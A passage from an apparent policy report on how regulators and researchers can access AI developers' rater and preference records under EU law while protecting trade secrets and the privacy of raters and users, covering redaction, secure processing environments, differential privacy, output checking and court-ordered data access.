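Delay is the mildest protection because the researcher eventually receives everything. A regulator can delay access by setting a later starting date in the reasoned request. Waiting until the developer has replaced the model would make the comparisons much less valuable to a rival, and the researcher could still calculate an accurate error rate for the old model. Delay is a poor choice when a risk is urgent, and the developer must promise to keep the records in the meantime.

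Redaction removes particular passages and leaves the rest readable. For example, the public version of the Justice Department's trial slides hides some figures but still shows which of Google's systems learned from ratings. A developer could similarly cut hidden test questions, vendor names and unreleased products from its instructions. It should mark where and why it made each cut, so that the researcher can tell when one affects a conclusion. METR was able to point out such effects in its account of OpenAI's agents. Redaction works badly for the comparisons themselves, because an expert can't check an answer with the important sentence missing.

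A researcher who gets a summary never sees the original wording. A summary may be enough for quality rules, since a researcher could learn most of what matters from "the vendor dismissed raters who failed one test in five". A summary of instructions is riskier, because the company chooses what to include. Under Article 14 of the delegated regulation, a regulator can consult independent experts before deciding on an amendment, and one of them could compare the summary with the original. A summary can't replace the preference comparisons, because the researcher needs the full answers to find the wrong ones.

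If the details are essential, the researcher can inspect the records without copying them, usually in a secure processing environment. This protects secrets better than handing over a file and preserves far more of the evidence than a summary. The regulator decides whether such an environment is necessary. Once it has decided, the company can't restrict standard analytical tools in ways that would hinder the research unless the reasoned request includes those restrictions.

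The strictest arrangement adds a confidentiality agreement that binds the researcher after the inspection ends. Regulators can take such agreements into account when they set the conditions of access. Terms copied from a court case could suit research badly. Under the Google judgment, for example, members of the committee that oversees the data sharing can't make any public statements about their work. A vetted researcher who signed that clause couldn't keep the commitment to publish.

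The agreement should list what is confidential, such as named test questions and unpublished product plans, and say when each restriction expires. Like the licence for Google's competitors, it could limit use of the data to the approved study and forbid resale. It should also ban using the data to train a model. It should guarantee the researcher's right to publish the approved-but-wrong rate, the margin of error, the method and a description of anything the developer withheld. The developer could ask the researcher to remove a listed secret from a draft, but not to remove a result because it was embarrassing.

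## Protecting the privacy of raters and users

A confidentiality agreement that protects a developer's secrets may not protect the privacy of the people in the developer's records. Rater logs show how fast raters work, what mistakes they make and what opinions they hold. The comparisons may also contain prompts that ordinary users wrote without expecting a researcher to read them. Researchers studying wrong answers that raters approved don't need names or ages, but they do need the full text of the prompts and a number that links each rater's judgements, either of which can identify people.

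### What could happen to raters and users

Raters have the most to fear from the vendors they work for. A vendor already knows how quickly each rater works and which hidden tests the rater failed. It usually doesn't know how many of the rater's approved answers were wrong, because nobody has checked them. If a researcher publishes that figure by rater ID, the vendor can look up a rater with many errors and dismiss them, even if a 70-second time limit caused the errors.

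Relations between raters and their employers can already be tense. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google, had laid off more than 200 of them amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Two complained to the US labour board that the company had dismissed them unfairly, one of them for raising pay transparency. Their allegations did not involve research data, but a rater who had read about them might well object to an outsider studying the logs.

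A rater's choices can also reveal their opinions. Someone who consistently prefers sympathetic answers about gay rights could be in danger in a country that punishes homosexuality.

Users face a different risk, because their prompts may describe an illness, a debt or a problem with a visa. Prompts can also name relatives or colleagues who have never used the chatbot. A researcher could use the record of who wrote each prompt to sample only those from raters or the developer. But the error rate in that sample might not hold for the questions users ask.

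### What raters may want published

Raters can benefit from disclosure as well as secrecy. Many have signed confidentiality agreements and can't describe their work in public, so a study may be the only way for outsiders to learn about it. Readers will be less inclined to blame raters for approving wrong answers if the log shows that they had about a minute per answer, or if they were instructed to reward "complete" replies.

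Raters might also want the public to know what they earn per task, whether the vendor pays for training and tests, and why it rejects work. The 2025 transparency index found that companies disclose little of this.

Researchers can publish pay and time limits without exposing anyone if they report them by country or type of work and leave out very small groups. They should also promise raters that neither the developer nor the vendor will receive results for individuals. The access agreement could forbid both companies from using the study to discipline anyone. Consulting raters or a union before finalizing the plan would help researchers learn which disclosures raters consider useful and which dangerous.

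### Why replacing names with numbers isn't enough

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, gives each worker an identifier of letters and digits. Researchers used to publish these identifiers with their data because they believed the identifiers were anonymous. In *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous*, Lease, Hullman and colleagues (2013) reported that the same identifier was also used for the worker's Amazon customer account. Searching for it could sometimes reveal a public profile with the worker's name, photograph, product reviews and wish list.

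The remedy is to give every rater a new random number for each study. The number must not appear in any other system, and the researcher should never receive the key that connects it to the rater's old number.

Rating records can reveal personal information even when they are published under pseudonyms. On X's Community Notes, volunteers write notes that add context to posts and rate each other's notes. X publishes the rating records under pseudonyms, along with the code that decides which notes to show. The code estimates each volunteer's viewpoint from their ratings, and this estimate often tracks political opinion. A colleague who works out a volunteer's pseudonym, perhaps from a note the volunteer mentioned, can see all of that person's ratings and infer their politics.

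Community Notes shows that a company can publish linked rating records on a large scale. But its volunteers chose to join a programme that publishes ratings, and paid raters have had no such choice.

Giving raters new ID numbers doesn't protect them from a vendor that still has the original log. If a researcher published an unusual pattern, like that of the PRISM rater who gave the same greeting three very different scores, the vendor could search the log for it and identify the rater. Researchers should therefore describe patterns across many raters, and either invent their examples or change them beyond recognition.

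### How background details single people out

Suppose a vendor has 2,000 raters and the researcher asks for each one's country, age band, gender and specialism. With 8 countries, 5 age bands, 3 genders and 10 specialisms, the number of possible combinations, or cells, is

8 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 1,200

That leaves an average of 1.7 raters per cell. If raters fell into cells at random, with every cell equally likely, about 19 per cent of raters, or 380 people, would be alone in their cell. If one of them were a woman in her fifties in Italy who rated chemistry answers, anyone who knew those facts could find her record without knowing her rater number.

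Without specialism, there are 120 cells with an average of 16.7 raters each. Under the same assumption, almost nobody would be alone in a cell. But real raters aren't spread so evenly. A vendor may have 400 men in their twenties in India and one woman over 65 in Brazil, so the researcher has to check the smallest cells as well as the average.

A reasonably large cell in a table can still reveal each person's result if everyone in it has the same one. If a table shows that all six older raters in Ireland failed a quality test, their manager can tell that each of them failed without knowing which record belongs to whom.

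The simplest protection is not to ask for raters' background details. Calculating the approved-but-wrong rate and its margin of error requires no information about raters except their rater numbers. A researcher studying specialists could request raters' specialism but not their age, gender or country. Leaving out these details makes some mistakes in interpretation harder to spot. For example, Movva and colleagues needed raters' political views to see that Community Alignment raters probably didn't dislike sustainability as such. Researchers could request such details later, in broad categories, if they need them to explain an odd result.

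### Adding noise to published results

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one record or person from a published result. A computer adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if that record or person were missing. For every possible result,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more protection. At a budget of 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. Someone who thought there was an even chance that a record was in the data could become at most 62 per cent sure after seeing the result.

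For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The standard deviation of the noise, its typical size, is

√2 × Δ / ε

Here Δ is the most that the protected record or person can change the count. One comparison can change the number of wrong approvals by 1, so protecting a single comparison takes noise with a standard deviation of √2 / 0.5, or about 2.8. Protecting a rater who made 250 comparisons raises the standard deviation to about 707, because that rater could change the count by 250.

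The last column of the table shows the effect on a rate calculated from 1,300 comparisons.

| What the noise protects | Largest change to the count | Standard deviation of the noise | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| A rater with 10 comparisons | 10 | 28 | 2.2 |
| A rater with 250 comparisons | 250 | 707 | 54 |

Protecting single comparisons barely reduces accuracy but gives raters little privacy, because their other comparisons remain exposed. The middle row applies to the sample of 130 raters with ten records each. The noise would widen that study's margin of error from 3 points to a little over 5, a real loss that still leaves the result usable. Taking a few records from each of many raters therefore helps both privacy and accuracy.

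Noise of 707 in a count would swamp the results of a study of 1,300 comparisons. In a study of 500,000, with 2,000 raters making 250 comparisons each, it would change a rate by only 0.14 percentage points. Using a sample that large works for things a computer can count, such as skipped questions or judgements made in under a minute, but not for the approved-but-wrong rate, because experts can't check half a million answers.

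Researchers can't publish an individual rater's error rate under this kind of protection. If a rater approved 50 wrong answers out of 250, noise of 707 could easily turn the 50 into 600 or a negative number. A better formula won't fix this, because the protection is meant to hide whether the rater was in the data at all. Researchers can still compare individual raters in a secure environment and publish a finding about the group, such as how strongly mistakes by the same rater are correlated.

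Every further result uses up more of the budget. Ten counts at 0.5 each add up to 5, which could turn the even chance in the earlier example into near certainty. To keep the total at 0.5, the researcher would have to make each count ten times noisier. This protection is much more practical for a team that plans to publish one overall rate than for one that wants separate rates for every country and subject. For a single rate from a large sample, the team could reasonably do without noise and rely on checks of the results before release.

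### Removing identifying text from prompts

Adding noise to the prompts can't protect them, because an expert has to read what the user wrote. The most detailed official attempt to make such text safe to share is the European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 on Google's search data. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest technology companies, requires Google to anonymise these data and share them with competing search engines.

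Google's original method kept a query only if enough people had typed exactly the same words. It removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. It removed only 30 to 40 per cent of total search volume, PPC Land reports, because popular searches make up much of the traffic. The Commission now tests the parts of a query separately.

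| | Google's rule from 2024 | Commission's rule of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must be common | The whole query | Each word, name, address or number in it |
| How common | At least 30 signed-in users worldwide in 13 months | More than 50 signed-in users in Europe in 13 months |
| Long queries | No separate limit | Removed unless shorter than a limit that 95% of unique queries in the language fall below |
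| Details about the user | Country and device, where enough users viewed the result | Region, language and device, in groups of at least 1,000 users |
| Unique queries removed | 90–100% | 10–20%, before the limit on length |

Under the new rule, Google must also remove account names, internet addresses and exact times. It may link at most three related queries from the same user. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other datasets, delete it after 13 months, never try to identify anyone, and pass independent audits.

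Competitors had complained that the old dataset was useless. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), DuckDuckGo argued that it lacked more than 99 per cent of distinct queries, and the Czech search engine Seznam estimated that only 2 per cent of the unique data would be productive. Google replied that its method was state of the art and that its threshold was lower than those other companies use. But only one company had licensed the dataset by the time of the decision, and it had acquired just a small sample.

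Google's main objection to the new rule is that a combination of common words can identify someone even if each word is harmless. It also considers the limit on length arbitrary. Google announced that its security team had linked queries in the Commission's draft dataset to named users in less than two hours. The Commission answered that Google had spent at least two months on its tests, with 10 to 15 engineers, and had selected worst cases. The tests also left out the contracts and security controls that bind recipients.

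Google is right in principle about combinations of words. The Commission doesn't claim that its filter alone makes the data anonymous, and relies on contracts and audits to reduce the remaining risk. The Commission's evidence is also fairly limited. In one test, a language model grouped queries that might have come from the same person, and reviewers examined only the five most sensitive of 30,000 groups. None of the five directly identified anyone. Google also found a mistake in the report by the Commission's experts, which gave a 20 per cent success rate for linking very similar queries in groups of 5,000 when the true figure was about 50 per cent. But after the tests, the Commission raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000 in its final rule, which makes linking queries harder.

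### Applying the search rules to a chatbot

Google's old rule would remove nearly every prompt from a preference dataset, because few people ask a chatbot a long question in identical words. It would certainly remove the question about boiling well water for a baby. The Commission's rule would keep that question because each of its words is common enough, but it might remove the whole record if the parent had named a small local water company.

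The new rule could still make an error rate look too low, as a vendor's own filtering can. It removes prompts with rare words, which are often about specialised subjects, such as an unusual medicine, where raters may make more mistakes.

An automatic filter makes sense for Google, whose old dataset alone had around 30 billion rows a quarter, but a person can edit 1,300 comparisons by hand. At three minutes each, reading them all and replacing names and addresses with general descriptions would take 65 hours. The editor should keep any detail that affects the right answer, such as a baby's age or the dose of a medicine, and should edit the chatbot's answers too, because they may repeat what the user wrote.

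Privacy protections should also cover people named in the prompts. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to anonymise only the person who searched, so a query can still contain someone else's name. Privacy law still protects that person. Sharing a prompt such as "My colleague Anna told me she has epilepsy" could harm Anna more than the user.

Raters who write their own prompts can also be identified from what they write. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs with a number in place of each user's name. Each number linked all of one user's searches, and one user was identified from queries that included numb fingers, a local landscaper and a particular surname. A rater number can make someone identifiable in the same way if it links dozens of prompts they wrote about their own life.

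The study needs both the rater numbers and the text, but no one has to see them together. The experts could receive the prompts and answers without rater numbers, and a statistician could receive the rater numbers and the experts' verdicts without the text. A record number that means nothing outside the study would connect the two files. This arrangement would also help keep the experts from knowing which answer the rater preferred.

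### The legal basis under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. Anyone who uses such information needs one of six legal grounds. A company that answers a reasoned request under the DSA can cite its legal obligation to do so as its ground. A university may be able to rely on its public task of doing research, depending on national law.

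A developer that shares records voluntarily will probably have to rely on its own or the researcher's legitimate interest. It must then show that the interest is defined, that using the data is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't override it, as European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains. "Improving AI" would be too vague, but "measuring how often raters approved wrong health answers between January and March" is specific enough to test. A sample of 1,300 with no names or ages is easier to justify as necessary than a full copy of the log.

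Consent is a doubtful legal basis if the raters' employer asks for it, since raters may not feel free to refuse. The GDPR normally forbids the use of health details and political opinions, and its exception for research depends on EU or national law with suitable safeguards. The GDPR applies to a European university even when the raters live in Kenya or the United States.

### Whether numbered records are personal data

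A researcher who receives numbered records without the key might argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to them. The EU's Court of Justice partly supported this view in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). An EU agency had collected written comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to a consultancy. The court held that coded data aren't necessarily personal for a recipient that can't realistically identify the people who supplied them. But the agency could identify them, so when it collected the comments, it still had to tell them who might receive their data, as National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) describes.

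The court also treated an opinion as closely linked to the person who holds it. Raters' choices and stated reasons are opinions too, so they are very likely personal data when the vendor holds them, even if the topic is as impersonal as boiling water. Developers and vendors could prepare for research access by naming researchers as possible recipients in their privacy notices to raters and users.

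EU lawmakers are trying to write the ruling into the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that information should not count as personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies objected that this went further than the ruling did.

The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 21 October. It would keep the current definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when coded data identify someone, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that critics still expect identifiers such as user numbers to regularly fall outside the GDPR. The Council would also exempt researchers from certain duties, according to The Brussels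 Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

None of this was law by late November 2026. Negotiations could not start until the European Parliament adopted its own position, which it had not yet done, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

Under an earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), both the transfer and the later use of coded data count as processing personal data if a recipient passes the data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it. A researcher who sent results for each numbered rater back to the vendor would be making such a transfer. The October text may differ, but researchers would be wise to treat rater logs as personal data in any case. Prompts can name people however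 the rater numbers are handled, and one recognisable prompt is enough to defeat the argument that the researcher can't identify anyone.

### Raters' rights under the Platform Work Directive

Raters in the EU may have further protection under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers companies that organise paid work at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The work can be done entirely online. Many vendors seem to qualify, since they hand out tasks through a website and score raters automatically with hidden tests. Raters aren't mentioned in the text, so the table applies the directive's general definition to some typical cases.

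| Rater | Probably covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer in France who takes tasks from a vendor's website | Yes | The vendor organises the work and monitors it automatically |
| Rater in Spain whom a subcontractor hired for the same website | Yes | The directive also covers work through intermediaries |
| Rater in Kenya working for the same vendor | No | The work takes place outside the EU |
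| Developer's employee in Dublin whose manager assigns the work in person | Probably not | No platform organises the work |

*How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) explains that the directive adds rules on transparency, human oversight and human review to those in the GDPR. A platform must tell workers what its automated systems monitor and which kinds of decision they make. It can't use those systems to infer a worker's political opinions. Only a person can decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand written reasons and a review.

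These rules would make it harder for a vendor to dismiss raters automatically because of an error rate, but a manager could still dismiss them for it. Raters in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for these protections, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law puts it into effect. The directive gives outside researchers no right to data, but it could help them indirectly. Raters or their representatives may learn which measurements the vendor keeps, and a researcher could then ask for those fields by name.

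Raters can also request their own records under the GDPR. Six Uber drivers used this right to ask how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and rated them. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to disclose some of the data, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on Netzpolitik. A rater could also ask a vendor for times, test results and the reasons for rejected work.

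The Digital Omnibus could weaken this right. The Commission's version could let a company refuse a request made for a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Under the Council's version, the company would have to show abusive intent, which is harder to prove.

Raters who request their own files and share them with a researcher are not a random sample, because they volunteer. The vendor could also withhold the prompts and answers from their files to protect users or trade secrets. But even a few dozen files could show rejected work or time limits that are missing from the log a developer supplies, and the researcher would then know to ask what else the developer left out.

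## Setting up a controlled environment for the analysis

Once a researcher has permission to study a developer's rater records, the developer can send a copy, provide a supervised room, or offer remote access to a secure processing environment. It can also run the researcher's code on the records and send back the results without showing the researcher the records.

| Arrangement | What the researcher can study | Who sees the queries | Cost | Typical failure |
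|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred copy | Everything in the copy, including full text, with any software | Only the research team | Low for the developer, but the university must secure the data | The copy leaks, and nobody can recall it |
| Supervised room | Full text, with the software on the room's computer | Whoever supervises the room, often the developer | High for long visits, because of travel and supervision | The rules make the work slow or prevent fact-checking |
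| Remote secure processing environment | Full text and statistics | The operator of the environment | High to build, lower for each later study | Missing software, slow computers, or a researcher who photographs the screen |
| Code sent to unseen data | Counts, averages and statistical models, but no text | The developer, if it approves the code | Low for researchers, though someone must review each query | The developer refuses a question, or the code fails on records its author has never seen |

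A supervised room suits a short visit better than a whole study, because it becomes expensive when experts have a lot to read. The 1,300 hours of checking would take two full-time experts a little over 16 weeks. Assuming that lodging costs $150 a night for each expert and a supervisor earns $40 an hour, the room would add about $60,000 to the $117,000 for the experts' time.

The rules of the room can also stop experts from doing their job. An expert who isn't sure whether boiling removes nitrate can't look it up on a computer with no internet connection. The simplest remedy is a second, connected computer on which experts can research the chemistry without typing in anything from the user's prompt. Experts working remotely can use their own computers for this, but it is hard to stop them from photographing the screen.

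Researchers can instead send code to run on data they never see, which avoids most of the problems with secure facilities and similar methods. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* argues that those methods limit what researchers can ask, make studies hard to repeat and leave researchers with significant legal liability, which it says they avoid if they never see the data. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops software for sending code this way, so it isn't a neutral judge. The method's drawback is that researchers learn only what their code is written to find, and they can't look at a strange record to see what went wrong.

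### What the DSA's rules allow

The European Commission's delegated regulation under the DSA is broad enough to cover all four arrangements. Its two main examples are sending the data to researchers through a suitable interface and placing the data in a secure processing environment that the company or a third party runs. It also allows "other access modalities", which could include running a researcher's code on data the researcher cannot see. EU law defines a secure processing environment as physical or virtual, so a supervised room can count as one.

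The regulator chooses the arrangement case by case. Companies must publish suggested arrangements for the data in their catalogues, but the regulator doesn't have to follow these or the applicants' own suggestions. It considers how sensitive the data are, the company's trade secrets, the applicants' network security and training, their plans for destroying the data, and any confidentiality agreement. A letter from a university confirming that it has suitable facilities would help an applicant.

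The arrangement must also let the researchers achieve the study's aims. A study of wrong answers would fail if the regulator only let researchers run code on data they could not see, and applicants should explain this in the application. A secure processing environment is the most likely choice for health comparisons that link each rater's judgements.

If the regulator requires a controlled environment, it must obtain documents showing that the operator gives each researcher a personal login, limits them to the approved data, keeps access logs and provides enough computing power. Computing power matters if researchers want to screen records with an AI grader, because the grader has to run inside the environment. Sending the records to an outside chatbot would take the data out of it.

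### The Five Safes

Statistical offices have long let researchers analyse confidential census, tax and business records. Many offices plan this access with a checklist called the Five Safes, which staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics devised in the early 2000s.

| Element | Question | Possible answer for a study of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | The study measures wrong approvals and won't train a model |
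| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Everyone has had training and signed the access agreement |
| Safe settings | Does the environment prevent misuse? | Researchers log in remotely and can't download or copy |
| Safe data | How much could the records reveal? | No names or ages, new rater numbers, edited prompts |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal a person or a secret? | A checker reviews everything before it leaves |

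The elements can compensate for one another. A statistical office that publishes a file for anyone to download must make the data themselves very safe, because it can't control the people or the setting. In a study of raters, experts need almost the full text, so the data will always carry some risk, and the controls on people, settings and outputs have to be stricter.

### How output checking works

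Researchers who want to take a table out of a secure processing environment must submit it to a checker, who approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. The most familiar test is a minimum cell size, the smallest number of people that any cell in a table may describe. Ten is a common rule of thumb in European official statistics.

Suppose researchers submit this invented table, in which each of 130 raters made ten comparisons:

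| Country | Raters | Comparisons | Preferred answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 58 | 580 | 110 |
| United States | 47 | 470 | 92 |
| Kenya | 19 | 190 | 41 |
| Ireland | 6 | 60 | 17 |
| Total | 130 | 1,300 | 260 |

Ireland fails a minimum of ten because it has only six raters. It would pass if the checker counted comparisons, so the access agreement should say that the minimum applies to raters. Deleting the Irish row isn't enough, because anyone could subtract the other three countries from the total and recover the 17 wrong answers. The checker could ask the researchers to combine Ireland with Kenya, which gives 25 raters and an error rate of 23 per cent.

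Subtracting figures in one release from those in another can also reveal an individual rater's result. If researchers publish a count for 130 raters and later a corrected count for 129, the difference is one rater's result. The checker therefore needs a record of everything the study has already released.

Some results, such as the longest time spent on a judgement or the highest error rate, are risky even outside a table because they describe a single rater. For rater data, the checker must also look for trade secrets, such as a hidden test question in a footnote or a line of the instructions in a code comment.

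A developer that checks the outputs itself sees unfavourable results before anyone else and could delay their release. It would be better for the environment's operator to check the outputs against an agreed list of secrets.

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Most of these controls require trusting whoever runs the computer. A secure enclave reduces the need for that trust. It is an area of the computer whose contents the processor shields even from the computer's owner. Encrypted data go in, the enclave decrypts and analyses them, and only the agreed result comes out.

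Both sides use remote attestation to check which program is running in the enclave before they send anything to it. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the program, which would change if even one line were different, and signs it with a key that outsiders can trace to the chip's manufacturer. Each side compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved and sends its data only if they match.

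Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025) note in *Private Map-Secure Reduce* that users must trust the hardware, and that an attacker may be able to learn something through a side channel, an indirect clue such as how long a calculation takes or how it uses memory. Attestation proves only which program ran, so a developer could still give that program incomplete records.

The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tried this method with Anthropic and OpenMined. The institute supplied a set of biology questions and Anthropic supplied a model. The enclave ran the questions through the model without revealing the questions to Anthropic or the model to the institute. The run took less than two hours once everything was in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025).

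The trial run used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, and questions that were also public. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its questions. Beers and Toner expect that using the method on the largest models will take significant engineering work. The main limitation for a preference study is that an enclave hides the data from people, including the experts who need to read them.

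### The argument for mutual privacy

A developer naturally wants to watch what researchers do with its data, but this can reveal how they plan to test it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluations need to protect both sides. They define the problem with sets. Write P for the information a party wants to keep private and R for the information it needs from the other party, with M for the model's developer and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem if both of these overlaps contain something:

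P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

A researcher studying raters needs the comparisons and the instructions, which the developer wants to protect. The developer needs assurance that the researcher is keeping to the agreed limits. The obvious way to get it is to inspect every query, but that would reveal activities the researcher wants to keep private.

Bucknall and colleagues give two main reasons for hiding the tests. The answers could end up in a model's training data, letting the model pass from memory. A developer could also improve its score without improving the product. They compare the second risk to Volkswagen's use of software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. A chatbot developer that saw researchers checking nitrate questions could correct its raters on nitrate and leave other health errors alone.

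Openness about evaluators' methods also has advantages, because others can't spot bad work if they can't see how it was done. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection to secrecy compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could check evaluators' quality instead. Developers can also help evaluators whose methods they know. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators more information about the model would bring many of the same benefits while keeping them independent.

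Mutual privacy matters less for old comparisons than for tests of a new model, because raters have already made their choices and the developer can't coach them to choose differently. Under the DSA, the regulator publishes the research topic and a description of the data, so the developer will know the subject. But researchers should still hide the test answers they use to measure their experts' accuracy, and hide the experts' verdicts until those verdicts are final. Secrecy matters more if they plan to repeat the study on the next model.

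Researchers can keep these things private without an enclave by using a trusted intermediary. Bucknall and colleagues suggest one that can see both sides' information and tell each side only what it needs to know. A third party running the secure processing environment could fill this role, and the DSA's rules allow for such an operator. But those rules don't stop a developer that runs the environment itself from reading the access logs, so applicants should ask for an independent operator.

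### Dailymotion's recommendation records

The clearest test of letting researchers run code on data they cannot see involved the French video platform Dailymotion. In 2023, Dailymotion worked with OpenMined and the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. The aim was to let outsiders study Dailymotion's recommendation algorithms without seeing its records.

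Four researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithms promoted suggestive videos. Dailymotion put data about 10 million recommendations on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data with the same structure. They wrote code using the mock data and submitted it with an explanation, and Dailymotion's staff reviewed each query by hand before running it.

Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Wagh and colleagues add that the main algorithm, which handled 77 per cent of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness, while two others recommended only videos in the lower half. The top tenth of videos received 75 per cent of the main algorithm's recommendations.

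The researchers never saw an individual record. They also relied on Dailymotion's own suggestiveness score, which combined signs of violence and sexual content, and couldn't check the score against the videos. A preference study that used this method would need the developer to label each answer right or wrong, which is what the study is supposed to check.

In a parallel study at LinkedIn, code that worked on the mock data had problems on the real data, which were larger and messier and contained many extreme values. Wagh and colleagues write that the mock data were sometimes misleading and that the researchers had to learn about the real data through repeated requests. In every OpenMined deployment up to the time Beers and Toner wrote, the company that owned the data could also refuse any question.

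### Matching ChatGPT users with their jobs

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examines how people in different occupations use the chatbot. OpenAI had the conversations, and an outside vendor had compiled job and education data from public sources. The researchers combined the two for about 130,000 users in a data clean room, a system that runs approved calculations on two organisations' data without showing either organisation the other's records.

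A committee of six co-authors, and then the data partner, had to approve every analysis that used the job data. The clean room returned no result for a group of fewer than 100 users. If 99 users were anaesthetists, for example, the results would place them in a wider group such as medical professionals. Under that rule, researchers could publish only the total from the invented table of 130 raters, because no country in it has 100.

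The team handled the conversations separately, and none of its members read a user's message. One program removed personal details, and language models then sorted the messages by topic and purpose. The researchers tested the sorting by comparing the models' labels with human judgements of WildChat, a public set of conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

This was hardly outside access, since six of the seven authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. The method is better suited to studying what people talk about, where a few mislabelled topics have little effect on a broad trend, than to studying wrong answers. An AI grader's accuracy on public chats may not carry over to a developer's private comparisons, which may be harder and come from newer models.

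### OpenAI's data in the copyright cases

Opponents in court have seen more of OpenAI's data. Authors suing the company in California won the right to inspect its training data on a computer isolated from the internet and other networks, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism reported that the secure room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and that visitors could take notes but not bring in devices or copy data. According to TechStory, OpenAI's representatives supervised the transfer of those notes at the end of each day, and this may have shown the company what interested its opponents.

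The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over one complete dataset, English Colang. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the judge let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of public filings and told both sides to update their security plan. The court addressed concerns about secrecy by setting stricter conditions on access, not by refusing it.

In the New York lawsuits by news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only under secure conditions. The dispute over users' conversations is more useful for planning a study of raters, because it concerned who should search the data. Under a protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, OpenAI was to draw two samples of five million rows each, use its best efforts to anonymise them and search the prompts itself for the publishers' names, their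 web domains and the word "paywall". Outsiders who rely on such searches will miss anything they didn't think to search for.

OpenAI wanted to search a sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only what it found. The magistrate judge rejected this and ordered the company to produce the whole anonymised sample. A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

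The parties still don't trust each other's accounts of what is possible. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets. This is one side's allegation, but an academic who has to rely on a developer's searches could face the same dispute without a judge to settle it.

The reported orders covered training data, source code and users' conversations, but none mentioned rater logs. Experts in a lawsuit also work for one side and generally can't publish confidential material, so their access is a precedent for reading sensitive records under restrictions, but not for publishing what they learn.

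### From a synthetic sample to released results

Suppose a regulator has approved a study of how often raters preferred wrong health answers. An independent data centre runs the secure processing environment, and the team has permission to read a random sample.

The team begins with 500 synthetic records that have the same fields as the real ones. Given LinkedIn's experience, it asks for irregular cases as well as clean ones: missing times, skipped questions, a window left open overnight, and raters with very different amounts of work. It marks the preferred answer as wrong in 100 of the records and checks that its code reports 20 per cent as wrong. Because the records contain no secrets or data about real people, the team can do this work on its own computers.

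The data centre then installs the code and runs it on the real records. The first run returns only a description of the data, such as the number of records and the share with no recorded time, so that the team can correct the code. The next run draws 3,250 comparisons at random. Someone then has to decide which of them contain a health claim that an expert can check, which takes about 54 hours at a minute each and leaves around 1,300 comparisons.

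Experts read those 1,300 through a remote screen that doesn't allow copying. They see the prompt and all the answers but not the rater's number or choice. When their verdicts are final, the code combines them with the raters' choices and counts 260 preferred answers that were wrong.

That number doesn't show whether the answers misled the raters. Two researchers therefore read 60 of the 260 comparisons in full while a member of the data centre's staff supervises. They also see the instructions in force, the time spent and the rater's stated reason, but not the rater's number. They sort the cases by what seems to have gone wrong:

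| What the researchers find | Invented result | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
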